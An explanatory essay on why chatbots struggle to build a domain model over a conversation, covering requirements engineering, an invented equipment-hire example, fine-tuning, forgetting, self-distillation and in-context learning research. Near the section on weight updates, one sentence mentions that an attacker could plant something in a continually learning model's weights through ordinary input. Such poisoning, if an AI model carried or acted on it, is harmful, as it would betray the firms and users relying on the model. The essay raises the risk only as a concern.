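# Why chatbots struggle to build a domain model over a conversation, and how people learn a domain differently

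## What a domain model is, and what is claimed about chatbots

A domain is a part of the world with its own concepts and rules, such as equipment hire or hospital admissions. People who build software for a domain often know little about it at first. They spend weeks talking with people who work in it, asking questions, showing drafts and taking corrections. By the end they have a domain model, which is a connected representation of the domain's concepts, relations and rules. From it they can work out consequences that nobody told them. A chatbot can take part in the same conversations. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. People disagree about whether such a program builds a domain model during a conversation, and the disagreement is confusing because those who say it doesn't are denying several different things.

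The term "domain model" has two uses. In software engineering it is often a document. Silva (2024), in *AI Assisted Domain Modeling Explainability and Traceability*, describes it as an abstract representation of selected elements of a domain, which domain experts and modelling experts produce together; usually it is a diagram. The term can also mean what the modeller understands while drawing the diagram. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that in programming the understanding matters more than the written product. *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, by the software engineer Goedecke, retells his argument: the main product of engineers' work is their "theory" of how the program works, and the code is a by-product. Someone can copy a diagram without seeing what follows from it, and an experienced clerk at a hire desk may understand the domain without ever having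 drawn one. The dispute about chatbots concerns this understanding, or whatever serves the same function in a machine.

### Requirements, specifications and the link between them

Analysts usually build a domain model because somebody wants a system. A requirement is something the people concerned want to be true in the domain once the system is in use. A specification is a statement of how the system must behave, in prose or in a formal language. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out how the two connect in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a student glossary drawn from that paper, explains the difference by grammatical mood. Domain knowledge is in the indicative: it describes the surroundings as they are without the machine, or in spite of it. Requirements and specifications are in the optative, the mood of wishes. With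 K for the domain knowledge, S for the specification and R for the requirements, the relation is

K, S ⊢ R

where the sign ⊢ means that one can prove what stands on its right from what stands on its left.

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) uses a lift as an example. The customer wants the car to rise to a floor and stop there. The machine can't detect the car's position directly; it can only switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels a further 8 inches after the motor stops. A designer needs both facts to know that cutting the motor when the sensor comes on will leave the car a quarter of an inch below the floor.

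Jackson also insists that R must follow from the domain knowledge and the specification with no further knowledge of the environment. Any unstated assumption in the reasoning therefore belongs in K, and finding these assumptions is most of the work. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, show this to their students with a traffic light. The specification guarantees that crossing directions never have green together, and the requirement is that crossing traffic does not collide. The requirement follows only if we also assume that drivers obey the law and cars work. They list three possible faults when a proof of this kind fails: the requirements are wrong or unreasonable, the system does too little, or the analysts have assumed too little about the environment.

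The proof has a second condition, that K and S must not contradict each other. *Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (Jureta, 2015) explains that in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent specification would "satisfy" every requirement. Jureta also considers removing K, and finds that analysts could then design a system without regard for its surroundings, which would no longer be a problem worth solving. Zave, in her own account of the work, calls the environment "the only thing" when it comes to requirements.

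Few analysts write out such proofs, and Godfrey and colleagues admit that theirs is "hand-wavy". The relation still helps locate what is missing.

### An invented example: when is a hire closed?

Suppose a firm hires out diggers and generators. One of its experts explains that a hire is "closed" when the firm invoices it, even if the machine is still on a building site. A little later, the expert says that late fees on an overdue hire stop when the hire closes. The conversation moves on to deliveries and damage. Many turns later, while answering a question about something else, the expert mentions that a disputed invoice does not close a hire.

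So late fees keep growing for as long as a dispute lasts. Nobody said this, and the expert may never have noticed it. A customer who queries a wrong bill owes more for every day the firm takes to reply. A good analyst would ask whether this is meant to deter disputes or is an accident of two rules that different people wrote in different years.

The late remark also breaks a specification. Suppose the requirement is that the firm charges late fees on an overdue hire until the hire closes and no longer, and the specification is that the billing program stops adding fees when a clerk enters the invoice. The proof that the specification meets the requirement holds under the expert's first account but fails after the correction, because the program stops the fees while the hire is still open. Repairing the specification takes more than changing a line of code. If customers dispute their bills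 by telephone, the dispute is what Jackson calls a private event of the environment, and the program has no access to it until somebody records it.

Much of the difficulty sits in the word "closed". Jackson warns against taking everyday nouns as firm ground: is a cancelled flight a flight, and can two planes fly one flight between them? His remedy is to pick out a few things that people can recognise reliably, write down the rule for recognising each (he calls this a designation), and define everything else from them. The firm can recognise an invoice and, with some care, a dispute. "Closed" is then only an abbreviation, and the expert's correction changes what it abbreviates:

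- before: Closed(h) = Invoiced(h)
- after: Closed(h) = Invoiced(h) and not Disputed(h)

When a word's definition changes, every rule that contains the word changes too. In conversation, though, experts do not announce that they are revising a definition. Jackson writes that when nobody has fixed the terms, readers start from the ordinary meaning and adjust it as they go. If a statement seems false, they reinterpret a word when they should challenge the statement. His example of the harm this can do is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, to which a misleading indicator contributed. The indicator showed that a valve was shut when it was open, because it tracked the current in the electromagnet that worked the valve rather than the valve's position.

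### Where a chatbot can hold knowledge

A chatbot can hold what the expert knows in its weights, its context or its conversational memory. The weights are numbers in the model that training sets and ordinary use doesn't change. They hold what the model learned in training, such as what invoices are, how hire firms commonly work and what "closed" usually means. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces a reply, including the conversation so far. Conversational memory is text from earlier exchanges that the chatbot's software saves outside the model and later puts back into the context.

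*On Programming with Agents*, from the code editor company Zed, describes a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and some randomness, and returns a likely next token. The software calls this function repeatedly, adding each new token to the text, until the reply is complete. When the user writes again, the software sends the whole conversation again. *Cannot Learn*, an entry in an online collection of obstacles to working with these models, says that what passes for memory in such tools is the model re-reading every message each time. This is easy to misjudge because a chat window looks like a continuous exchange with one listener.

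By the sixtieth turn of the hire firm conversation, the context still contains the original statement that invoicing closes a hire and, thousands of words later, the correction about disputes. The model has to reconcile the two again for every reply that depends on when a hire closes, whereas an analyst who has taken in the correction has one up-to-date understanding of the rule.

Conversational memory reaches the model only as text in the context, so the model has just two sources when it replies, its weights and that text. Memory affects only which text is in the context. If the software has saved "a hire closes when invoiced" and left out the exception, next week's conversation starts from the wrong rule. Goedecke, in *What's so hard about continuous learning?*, does not count such notes as learning. He compares them to the tattoos that the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new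 memories, uses to record facts.

### Five tests of having a domain model

Neither a fluent summary of the conversation nor a neat diagram is enough to settle whether a chatbot has a model of the hire business. The definition and Zave and Jackson's relation suggest what to look for:

1. Answering a question whose answer nobody stated. Asked whether fees are mounting on an overdue digger whose invoice the customer disputes, the chatbot should derive the answer. This is the part of the definition about unstated consequences.
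2. Carrying a revision through to every dependent rule. If the firm also returned deposits when a hire closed, the remark about disputes would delay the deposit too. A connected representation differs from a list of facts in just this respect.
3. Using the knowledge in a new kind of task. Having discussed the rules in conversation, the chatbot should be able to write test cases for the billing program, or find the mistake in an old bill.
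4. Noticing a gap or a contradiction. The proof from K and S fails when K is incomplete and is worthless when K and S conflict, so somebody has to notice both. Here that means asking whether the firm intends to charge late fees during disputes, and whether a dispute that arrives a week after the invoice reopens a hire that had already closed.
5. Doing all this again next week, without the expert having to explain it a second time.

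A chatbot can seem to have learned the expert's rules when it is relying on what is already in its weights. In ordinary speech, people might well say that a hire closes when the machine comes back, and a chatbot that ignored the expert and used that meaning would still get some answers right. The table gives the answers, under the expert's stated rules, for a hire that has overrun its return date.

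| Do late fees run? | "Closed" means the machine is back | Expert's first account | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine out, invoice sent, no dispute | Yes | No | No |
| Machine out, invoice disputed | Yes | No | Yes |
| Machine back, invoice disputed | No | No | Yes |

The second row is the obvious question to ask after the correction, but it is a poor test on its own because the everyday meaning gives the correct answer for the wrong reason. Together with the first row, it is a fair test. The third row looks absurd, since the late fees are for a machine standing in the firm's own yard, but the expert has named no other event that stops the fees. A chatbot that answers "yes" there has followed the rules, and one that also questions the rules has met the fourth test.

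All five tests concern what a system does, so they don't settle the metaphysical question of whether a machine can have a theory. Goedecke mentions people who believe that only a human mind can have one, however well a machine performs. He has some sympathy with this as a metaphysical view, but none as a practical one.

### Four versions of the claim

The simplest version of the claim is that a model's weights do not change. *Cannot Learn* lists fixed weights as the first of two basic limitations, arguing that nobody can teach a model a coding style by talking to it. Goedecke contrasts a model, which stays as capable as it was when first used, with a new employee, who grows familiar with a firm's systems and may become a domain expert.

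A much stronger version of the claim is that no structured representation of the domain forms at all. Goedecke reports that this is a common view among programmers, who say, in Naur's terms, that language models cannot develop a theory of a system. Zed's *Why LLMs Can't Build Software*, from August 2025, comes close to this view. It argues that good engineers keep one mental model of the requirements and another of what the code does, and work by comparing them. Language models, it argues, cannot maintain either clearly, because they miss what the context leaves out, give too much weight to recent text and invent details. This is a weaker claim than saying that no model ever forms, and it is qualified with "for now" and "beyond a certain complexity". Goedecke rejects the strong version, citing the logs of AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools), in which he finds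 hypotheses about a codebase, attempts to confirm or refute them, and revisions. He accepts that working code alone would be weaker evidence, since an agent might be matching the case to theories in its training data, or building a local theory just good enough for one change.

A possibility between these is that the model forms a representation but does not use it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation deployable if it plays a causal role in the model's response, and inert if an observer can decode it from the model's internal activity but the model does not use it for the task. They conclude that the representations open-weights models (those whose weights the developers publish) form from their context are largely inert.

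The last version of the claim is that nothing lasts beyond the conversation. *Cannot Learn* says that knowledge vanishes when a session resets, so the user has to serve as the model's memory. Goedecke argues that agents do build theories, but he thinks their real handicap is having to rebuild them from scratch every time they start. Like Naur, he doubts that documentation can fully capture a theory. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) calls continual learning a huge bottleneck. Continual learning means learning that continues after deployment and accumulates without erasing earlier knowledge.

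These versions predict different failures at the hire firm. Fixed weights alone shouldn't cause any within a single conversation, because the expert's rules are all in the context, and good enough notes might carry them over to the next week. If no structured representation forms, the chatbot should go wrong wherever the firm's usage differs from ordinary usage, as in the first and third rows of the table. If one forms but doesn't affect the output, there should be signs of it in the model's internal activity even though the test cases for the billing program come out wrong. If nothing lasts, the chatbot could give a faultless analysis on Monday and ask what "closed" means a week later.

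## What the weights supply, and why a conversation does not change them

A chatbot with no information about a particular hire firm can still draw on a good deal of information about the rental business in their first conversation. Its training text will have contained rental contracts, accounting guides and customers' complaints about late fees. It can ask about deposits, damage and extensions before the expert mentions them, whereas an analyst new to the trade might need days to learn that these matter.

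Most of this knowledge comes from one task, predicting the next token. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) gives the loss for a single prediction as

L(θ) = −log p_θ(x_{t+1} | x_1, …, x_t)

where θ stands for the weights and the right-hand side contains the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is small when that probability was high. Training changes the weights to lower the average loss over an enormous body of text, so they come to reflect what is usual in that text.

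Suppose (the figures are invented) that in 95 of every 100 training texts about equipment hire, "closed" means that the machine is back, and in the other five it means that the firm has sent the invoice. If nothing else in the text distinguishes the two uses, and the model gives the first meaning probability q, its average loss is −0.95 log q − 0.05 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.95. With no other clue, the model will therefore take "closed" to mean that the machine is back, which is a sensible guess for hire firms in general but wrong for this one.

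The expert's definition is another strong clue, so the chatbot can revise its first reading, though models sometimes cling to early guesses. The greater danger is what the expert leaves out. This expert never said that returning a machine stops the late fees, but the chatbot may assume it does, because it would at most firms. A reader of the specification is likely to overlook this rule because it is typical.

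The weights also affect how well a model can use what people tell it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, put descriptions of fictional celebrities into the context of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which then answered questions about them almost perfectly. When they replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, the model's scores fell significantly. They conjecture that a model uses a long context less effectively when it has no expectations about the words from training. A domain with much private jargon might then be difficult for two reasons, since the weights hold no meaning for the jargon and the model is worse at learning its meaning from the text.

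### What happens during one reply

The expert now types that a disputed invoice does not close a hire. The chatbot's reply takes five steps.

1. The software splits the whole conversation into tokens and looks up a list of numbers for each one. These lists are part of the weights.
2. The numbers pass through the model's layers, often several dozen of them. In each layer an attention step lets every position in the text draw on earlier positions, and then a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms each position separately. Both steps combine the incoming numbers with the weights. The results are the activations.
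3. From the activations at the last position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one.
4. For each further token the software repeats these steps, but to save work it keeps some of the activations of earlier positions, known as keys and values, in a cache.
5. When the reply is complete, the software discards the activations, or keeps the cache for a while in case the user writes again.

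The model uses its weights at every step but doesn't change them. The cache only stores results that the model could recompute from the same text. While the expert's correction is in the context, it can influence the activations of every later token. Once the software drops that text and the matching part of the cache, nothing of the correction remains in the model.

Praise and complaints don't change the weights either. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, points out that telling a model during a chat that it did well does not affect its weights. The developer may save the conversation and train a later model on it, and Goedecke guesses that OpenAI does this continually with output from its own products. Even then, the hire firm's rule would be one sentence in a vast training set, and it would reach a different model months later.

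### Writing a fact into the weights

Somebody who wants the rule in the weights has to train the model further, which is called fine-tuning. The simplest method uses the same loss as before. The trainer shows the model the sentence "A disputed invoice does not close a hire" and computes the loss. The trainer then works out the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

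θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step. If the model initially gives the word "close" a probability of 0.02 after "A disputed invoice does not", the loss on that word is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. Once repeated steps have raised the probability to 0.5, the loss is about 0.7.

A weakness of this method is that it trains each prediction after one particular opening. At each position in a training sentence, the gradient step raises the score of the token that came next and lowers the scores of the others, given the words before it. A clerk may never begin a sentence with "A disputed invoice does not" and may instead ask why a customer's late fees are still growing. No step has directly trained the model to mention disputes in response to that question.

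In one test of how much this matters, Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on 3,600 examples about the fictional celebrities. For one group of celebrities, the name always came before the description. The researchers then gave the model a description and asked it to choose between the right name and three wrong ones. Accuracy was near zero, below the 25% that guessing would give, because the model always chose names that had come at the end of a training sentence. The same model, without fine-tuning but with the entire dataset in its context, scored close to the maximum.

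They also built a dataset closer to a domain model. They took 110 real categories of animals and objects, with their properties and relations, replaced the words with invented ones, and wrote 2,200 short training documents that contained every fact the questions required. Some questions reversed a stated relation. Others required combining two facts, such as that dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded, to conclude that dogs are warm-blooded. Fine-tuning did better here than with the celebrities, even on reversals, probably because the model could also use other facts about a category to find the answer. Putting the documents in the context still gave better results overall. Both methods had difficulty with categories when the training set stated only one fact about them, their parent category. An expert's passing remark about disputes is much like such a fact.

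These results come from one old family of models, and mostly from tests with nonsense words. In a smaller version of the model, the advantage of context disappeared on some questions. The comparison is still careful, because both methods had the same information.

Lampinen and colleagues also found a remedy. Before fine-tuning, they had a language model read the documents in context and write rephrasings, reversals and consequences, which they added to the training data. Fine-tuning on the larger set often did better than only putting the documents in context. For the hire firm, this would mean training on "late fees continue during a dispute" and "the firm keeps the deposit until it has settled the dispute" as well as on the original remark. The method depends on the model first deriving the consequences correctly in context.

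Programmers have tried plain fine-tuning on their own code. Goedecke recalls that training a model on a company's codebase this way seemed the obvious next step in 2023, but says the idea has largely fizzled out because it does not reliably teach the model how the code works. He offers several possible explanations without committing to any, including that each piece of training data is too small to make much difference.

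### Why new training can erase old knowledge

Training harder brings a different problem, catastrophic forgetting. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) defines this as a drop in a model's performance on data or tasks it learned earlier, caused by training on new data. It cites findings that successive rounds of fine-tuning can damage a language model's reasoning, reading comprehension and ability to follow instructions.

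The cause is that the same weights serve many purposes. Let g_new be the gradient of the loss on the new sentence and g_old the gradient of the loss on something the model already does well. After one small step on the new sentence, the old loss is approximately

L_old(θ) − η (g_old · g_new)

If the two gradients point in roughly the same direction, their product is positive and the old loss falls too. If they are at right angles, the old loss doesn't change. If they point in opposite directions, the old loss rises, which means the model is forgetting. Teaching a model that "closed" means "invoiced" directly conflicts with what it has learned from other hire firms. The firm wants that change only in its own conversations, but a plain training step doesn't limit it to them.

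Sources disagree about how serious the problem is in large models. Transformer reports that forgetting is as inevitable in modern language models as it was in the tiny networks of 35 years ago, and mentions some evidence that larger models may forget more. In a May 2026 essay, *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Lampinen argues instead that wider networks forget less, partly because their gradients for different tasks are closer to right angles, and that pretraining also helps. He also points out that developers now train a model in several stages on very different material, which would not work if each stage erased the one before. This is a good argument about developers, who can mix old data with new and test the result, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to add a few facts to a finished model.

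*Denser ≠ Better* (2026) lists the common remedies as replaying old training data alongside the new, penalising certain changes to the weights, and keeping the model close to a reference copy. Replay is often impossible for outsiders, who do not have the old data. A popular alternative is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. Transformer likens it to putting a sticky note in a cookbook, which works for small changes but is a poor way to turn the cookbook into a repair manual.

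### Training while reading

Another line of research, test-time training, changes some of the weights while the model reads. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, counts 87 papers in this fast-growing field. The changes are usually temporary. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) distinguishes "fast weights", which adapt to the current text, from the pretrained weights, which remain fixed.

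*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) tested a very simple form of updating weights during reading, on open models with 1.7 to 27 billion weights. Each model read a book in chunks of 128 tokens, seeing only the last 2,048 tokens at any time. After each chunk, one gradient step changed part of the later layers. Models with standard attention then predicted the rest of the book better, with a loss 5 to 8% lower. The improvement was less than 1% for models that replace most of their attention with a method that needs less computation.

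The method improved prediction but not memory. On eight benchmarks, cutting a document down to its last 2,048 tokens lowered the unmodified models' scores by between 6 and 50 points. Letting the weights adapt to the whole document first recovered none of this loss. Saka concludes that the model had picked up style and vocabulary. In the hire conversation, the method might make a chatbot better at predicting how the expert talks but no better at recalling what the expert said about disputes.

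Saka also tried to train specific facts into the weights with the next-token loss. The models recalled 30% of the facts when asked in a chat, compared with 80% when the facts were in context. Their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 36 to 38 points, and the drop was about the same however long they were trained on the facts.

More elaborate systems, such as *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) from ByteDance and Peking University, train the model in advance to use its own updates. Saka notes that such methods reportedly improve recall after tens of billions of tokens of extra training. Google researchers have built an architecture called Hope, in which different blocks of weights change at different speeds. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a 2026 essay, describes a test in which models had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the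 other. Models using ordinary in-context learning lost the first language once they moved on to the second, while a version with three speeds of memory kept nearly all of it. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that this probably only makes a model "forget a little bit less". The largest version of Hope had 1.3 billion weights, which is very small by current standards.

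### Training a model to match its own better answers

The most promising results come from a technique called self-distillation. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles. The teacher sees a question x together with helpful material c, such as an expert's worked answer. The student sees only the question. The student writes an answer, and training brings the student's probabilities for each token closer to the teacher's. The loss is

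L(θ) = D_KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c) )

where π(· | x, c) is the teacher's distribution over answers, π_θ(· | x) is the student's, and D_KL measures how far apart they are, reaching zero when they match. In effect, the model learns to answer without the material as it would have answered with it. The student practises on answers of its own, which stay close to what it already does, and this seems to be why it forgets less.

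Shenfeld and colleagues tested the method on new facts, using Wikipedia articles on natural disasters of 2025 that the model (Qwen2.5, with 7 billion weights) had never seen. They asked it direct questions about the articles and indirect ones, such as which countries needed international aid that year.

| How the model got the facts | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions right |
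|---|---|---|
| No access to them | 0% | 0% |
| Training on the articles as plain text | 9% | 7% |
| Training on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| The correct article in the context | 91% | 100% |

Training on the plain text hardly worked, and it is the closest method here to feeding a transcript of the hire conversation into the model. Self-distillation worked almost as well as having the article in context. When Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model three skills in turn, it lost the earlier skills with ordinary fine-tuning but kept them with self-distillation. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) similarly reports that a model trained on a fixed set of its teacher's answers forgot more than one trained on its own answers.

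The method takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and still causes some forgetting. In a model with 3 billion weights, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from user conversations to future work. Their experiments began with articles already collected and questions already prepared, and doing that work would be much of the analyst's job at the hire firm.

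Saka's last experiment comes closer to that job. A program had to find which of 24 possible rules about triples of whole numbers was right by asking yes-or-no questions. It chose each question by how much information the answer was expected to give, and stopped when one rule had a probability above 0.9 or after 30 questions. The model then judged new cases with the rule in its context, and it was trained to give the same judgments without the rule. After training, two models scored 0.83 and 0.88, compared with 0.84 and 0.88 with the rule in context, and their performance in mathematics did not get worse. The experiment shows that a rule found by asking questions can be trained into the weights without the damage that plain training caused. However, the paper is a preprint by a single author, and a hire firm has no ready list of candidate rules to choose from.

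In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with more text in its context, so what the training adds to the weights can't be much better than what the model understood from that text. If the chatbot misreads "closed" during the conversation, self-distillation will train the misreading into the weights.

### Can a model learn to learn without changing its weights?

All these methods need somebody to run a training program. Steven Byrnes, a researcher in AI safety, argues that a model cannot avoid this by imitating people who learn. The connections in a person's brain keep changing as she studies a field for months. If a developer trained a model on everything she wrote during those months and then froze its weights, the model would have to reproduce, with activations alone, the outcome of a very long series of changes, each building on the last. Byrnes thinks the only practical way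 to find out where such a process leads is to run it by changing the weights, which is learning rather than imitation.

To illustrate this, Byrnes imagines removing all linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, from a model's training text and then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. He predicts that the model would fail on hard questions that the books do not answer directly. Eigenvectors make no sense to a reader who does not yet understand matrix multiplication, and a model has only a fixed number of layers in which to build one idea on another before it must produce a token. It can write notes to itself, but it processes the notes with the same weights, so they are as unintelligible as the textbooks.

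His critics reply that writing tokens removes the limit on the number of steps. A model can reach one conclusion, write it down in plain words and continue from there, and the cached activations of a good explanation could serve much the same purpose as changed weights. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, might teach it to write explanations it can use well. The critic who makes this case most fully concedes that current models are bad at it, but adds that much useful work, including much AI research, needs few new concepts.

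Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, and the nearest evidence is about much simpler tasks. In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a model on records of other programs learning by trial and error. They reported that it learned more efficiently than the programs it had copied, while its weights stayed fixed. Byrnes considers this misleading, since the test tasks closely resembled the training tasks.

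Byrnes's argument applies less to the hire firm than to a field whose concepts are nearly all new and depend on one another. The weights already cover invoices, disputes and deposits, and only the way this firm connects them is new. Lampinen and colleagues also showed models drawing correct inferences about invented categories in context, which counts against the claim that new terms are gibberish to them, although those inferences were only a few steps long.

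### Whether weight updates are needed, and what stands in the way

Some researchers think the problem is overrated. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI wrote *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* in answer to Patel, who had compared models unfavourably with employees who learn on the job. Lambert argues that continual learning as Patel describes it does not matter for the path AI is on, and Transformer quotes his view that further scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The *Overhang* essay argues similarly that large context windows with good retrieval may serve in place of learning, just as aeroplanes did not need to flap their wings. Lampinen allows that notes, retrieval and occasional distillation might together be enough, and that cost and technical difficulty may be holding them back.

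This seems largely right for drawing out a specification, because a firm's rules fit easily into a modern context window. In both comparisons above, facts in context did at least as well as plain fine-tuning, and they are easier to correct. When the expert changes the rule about disputes, somebody can edit a line of text, but they can't make a comparable edit to a rule spread across millions of weights.

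Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The *Overhang* essay states that no frontier model can yet learn by changing its weights after release, and no large developer appears to have announced a chatbot that can by early October. Businesses can already fine-tune some models. Google's Vertex AI platform, for example, lets customers train LoRA adapters for Gemini. But customers have to prepare the data and start the training themselves, so the model does not learn as its users talk. Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes Engram, a start-up whose founders want to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights. Because this is an investor's account of what the founders hope to do, it is weak evidence that anyone is using such a system.

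One obstacle to updating the weights for each user is that providers run models efficiently by processing many users' requests together on one set of weights. They would lose much of that efficiency if each user needed a different set. Applying every user's updates to the shared weights would avoid this, but it would carry one firm's meaning of "closed" into another firm's conversations. With LoRA adapters, each separate version needs only about as much extra memory as a short phone video, but somebody must still train and check each one.

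A model that keeps learning is hard to check. Goedecke argues that the difficult part of continual learning is making it automatic, because training needs constant supervision and a model left to learn from whatever it receives will probably get worse. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist quoted by Transformer, warns that safety tests done before release may no longer be valid for such a model. Chan, in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, notes that many methods of evaluation and alignment assume a single model that stays the same. Goedecke also warns that an attacker could sabotage a model by planting something in its weights through ordinary input, then waiting until somebody gives it access to payments.

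He also says a firm that had spent six months teaching its own copy of a model might have to start again when a better model came out, but it could give the new model a written list of its rules the same day.

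## How a model forms and uses new concepts given in its context

A firm that gives a chatbot a written list of its rules relies on in-context learning, in which examples or descriptions in a model's context change its behaviour without changing its weights. If somebody pastes in ten of the firm's past hires, each labelled open or closed, the model can often label an eleventh correctly, although nobody trained it on this firm's records. How well it does depends partly on how strongly its training favours some other rule, and partly on whether it can use what it has picked up from the text.

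### In-context learning as approximate Bayesian inference

In 2022 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues proposed that in-context learning resembles Bayesian inference, the method in probability theory for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. The usual way to write the idea is

p(y | x, D) = Σ_θ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D)

Here θ stands for a possible rule, no longer for the weights. D is the set of examples in the context, x is a new case and y is its answer. The formula averages the rules' predictions for the new case, counting each in proportion to the rule's probability given the examples. By Bayes's theorem, that probability, p(θ | D), is proportional to p(D | θ) p(θ), where p(θ) is the prior, the probability of the rule before the examples. For a language model, the prior comes from training. The claim is that the model's predictions are roughly what this calculation would give, not that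 the model carries it out explicitly.

The invented shares from the discussion of training give a probability of 0.95 that "closed" means the machine is back, and 0.05 that it means the firm has sent the invoice. The example also assumes that clerks record one hire in ten wrongly. The model then reads the records of several hires. In each case, the machine is still out, the firm has sent the invoice, and the clerk has marked the hire as closed.

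| Records read | Probability that "closed" means invoiced | Probability that the next such record says "closed" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

Each record multiplies the odds in favour of the invoice rule by nine, because the record has probability 0.9 under that rule and 0.1 under the other. Three records are therefore enough to overturn a strong expectation, and seven would be enough even if training had made the invoice rule as unlikely as one in a million. An ideal Bayesian learner needs only a little more evidence for a very strange rule than for a mildly unusual one, unless its prior for the strange rule is zero, in which case no number of examples will help. A real model probably never gives a rule a prior of exactly zero, but in practice it may still be unable to learn a rule whose combination of conditions no firm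 has ever written down.

Experts mostly explain rules in words, and one sentence can be as informative as many records. But if a rule is improbable enough beforehand, a listener can reasonably doubt even a plain statement of it. Suppose that a disputed invoice really does leave the hire open at one hire firm in 10,000, and that experts at the other firms would say so by mistake one time in a hundred. A Bayesian listener who hears the remark should still think it about 99% likely that the expert made a mistake, so the sensible response is to ask. A chatbot may well acknowledge the remark and still apply the common rule when it writes the specification.

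In early tests, models given new meanings for words showed a similar pull toward the ordinary meanings. In *MAGNIFICO*, Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2023) had eleven models turn questions into database queries. Each question contained a word with a made-up meaning, such as "heavy" for courses worth four credits. The larger models usually handled one such word after reading a one-line description of it, but they did worse the further the word's ordinary meaning was from the new one. Every model had more trouble when a question contained two new meanings, and all but the best two almost always failed.

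Patel and colleagues also put the description near the start of a conversation of at least 2,000 tokens. They scored each model relative to its results on the same questions in plain words. With familiar English words, GPT-3.5-Turbo's relative score was 91% when it read the description directly and 85% when it had to find the description in the conversation. With nonsense words, its score did not drop. They suggest that a model may pay less attention to a familiar word in a conversation because nothing about it looks odd, which would make "closed" a riskier term than private jargon. These models are long out of date, so the figures are of historical interest. Combining several new meanings still matters, because a domain model may contain dozens of them.

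### A hidden grid of words

To see whether a model forms a connected representation of something new, researchers need a structure that cannot have been in its training data. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (the title stands for "in-context learning of representations"), made one by placing everyday words at random on a grid. Suppose the arrangement is this:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
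|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | apple | bird | car | egg |
| Row 2 | house | milk | plane | opera |
| Row 3 | box | sand | sun | mango |
| Row 4 | rock | math | code | phone |

The model is given a random walk on the grid, but not the grid itself. The walk is a list of words produced by starting at one square and repeatedly moving up, down, left or right to a neighbouring square. One walk begins apple, bird, milk, sand, sun, plane, opera. The model has to predict the next word. After "plane", the valid words are car, milk, opera and sun, and the model's score is the total probability it gives to these four. Giving all sixteen words equal probability would score about a fifth on average.

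The main experiments used Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights. With a long enough walk, it predicted valid words most of the time. Park and colleagues also averaged the model's activations for each word and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. In the later layers, the sixteen points came to form a recognisable, slightly distorted grid. In a similar test, the experimenters arranged words in a ring, with "apple" and "orange" on nearly opposite sides. The points for these two words were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but nearly opposite each other by layer 26 because of where the experimenters had placed them.

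Since a plot can flatter, they also measured the Dirichlet energy, which shows how far apart the representations of neighbouring words are:

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the averaged list of activations for word i, and ‖h_i − h_j‖ is the distance between the lists for words i and j. A_ij is 1 if the words are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise, so only neighbours count. If a model represented each word only by its row and column, the grid's 24 pairs of neighbours would each be at a distance of 1, and the energy would be 24 (counting each pair once). The squared distances between all 120 pairs of words would add up to 640, so neighbours would contribute less than 4% of the total. If the representations were unrelated to the grid, neighbours would be no closer than other pairs and would contribute about 24/120, or 20%.

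The energy alone can mislead, because it is also zero when a model represents all sixteen words identically. In Llama, it fell as the walk went on but never reached zero, and the representations of the words stayed distinct. The energy reached its lowest point shortly before prediction accuracy started to climb steeply. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first works out the structure and then uses it to make valid predictions.

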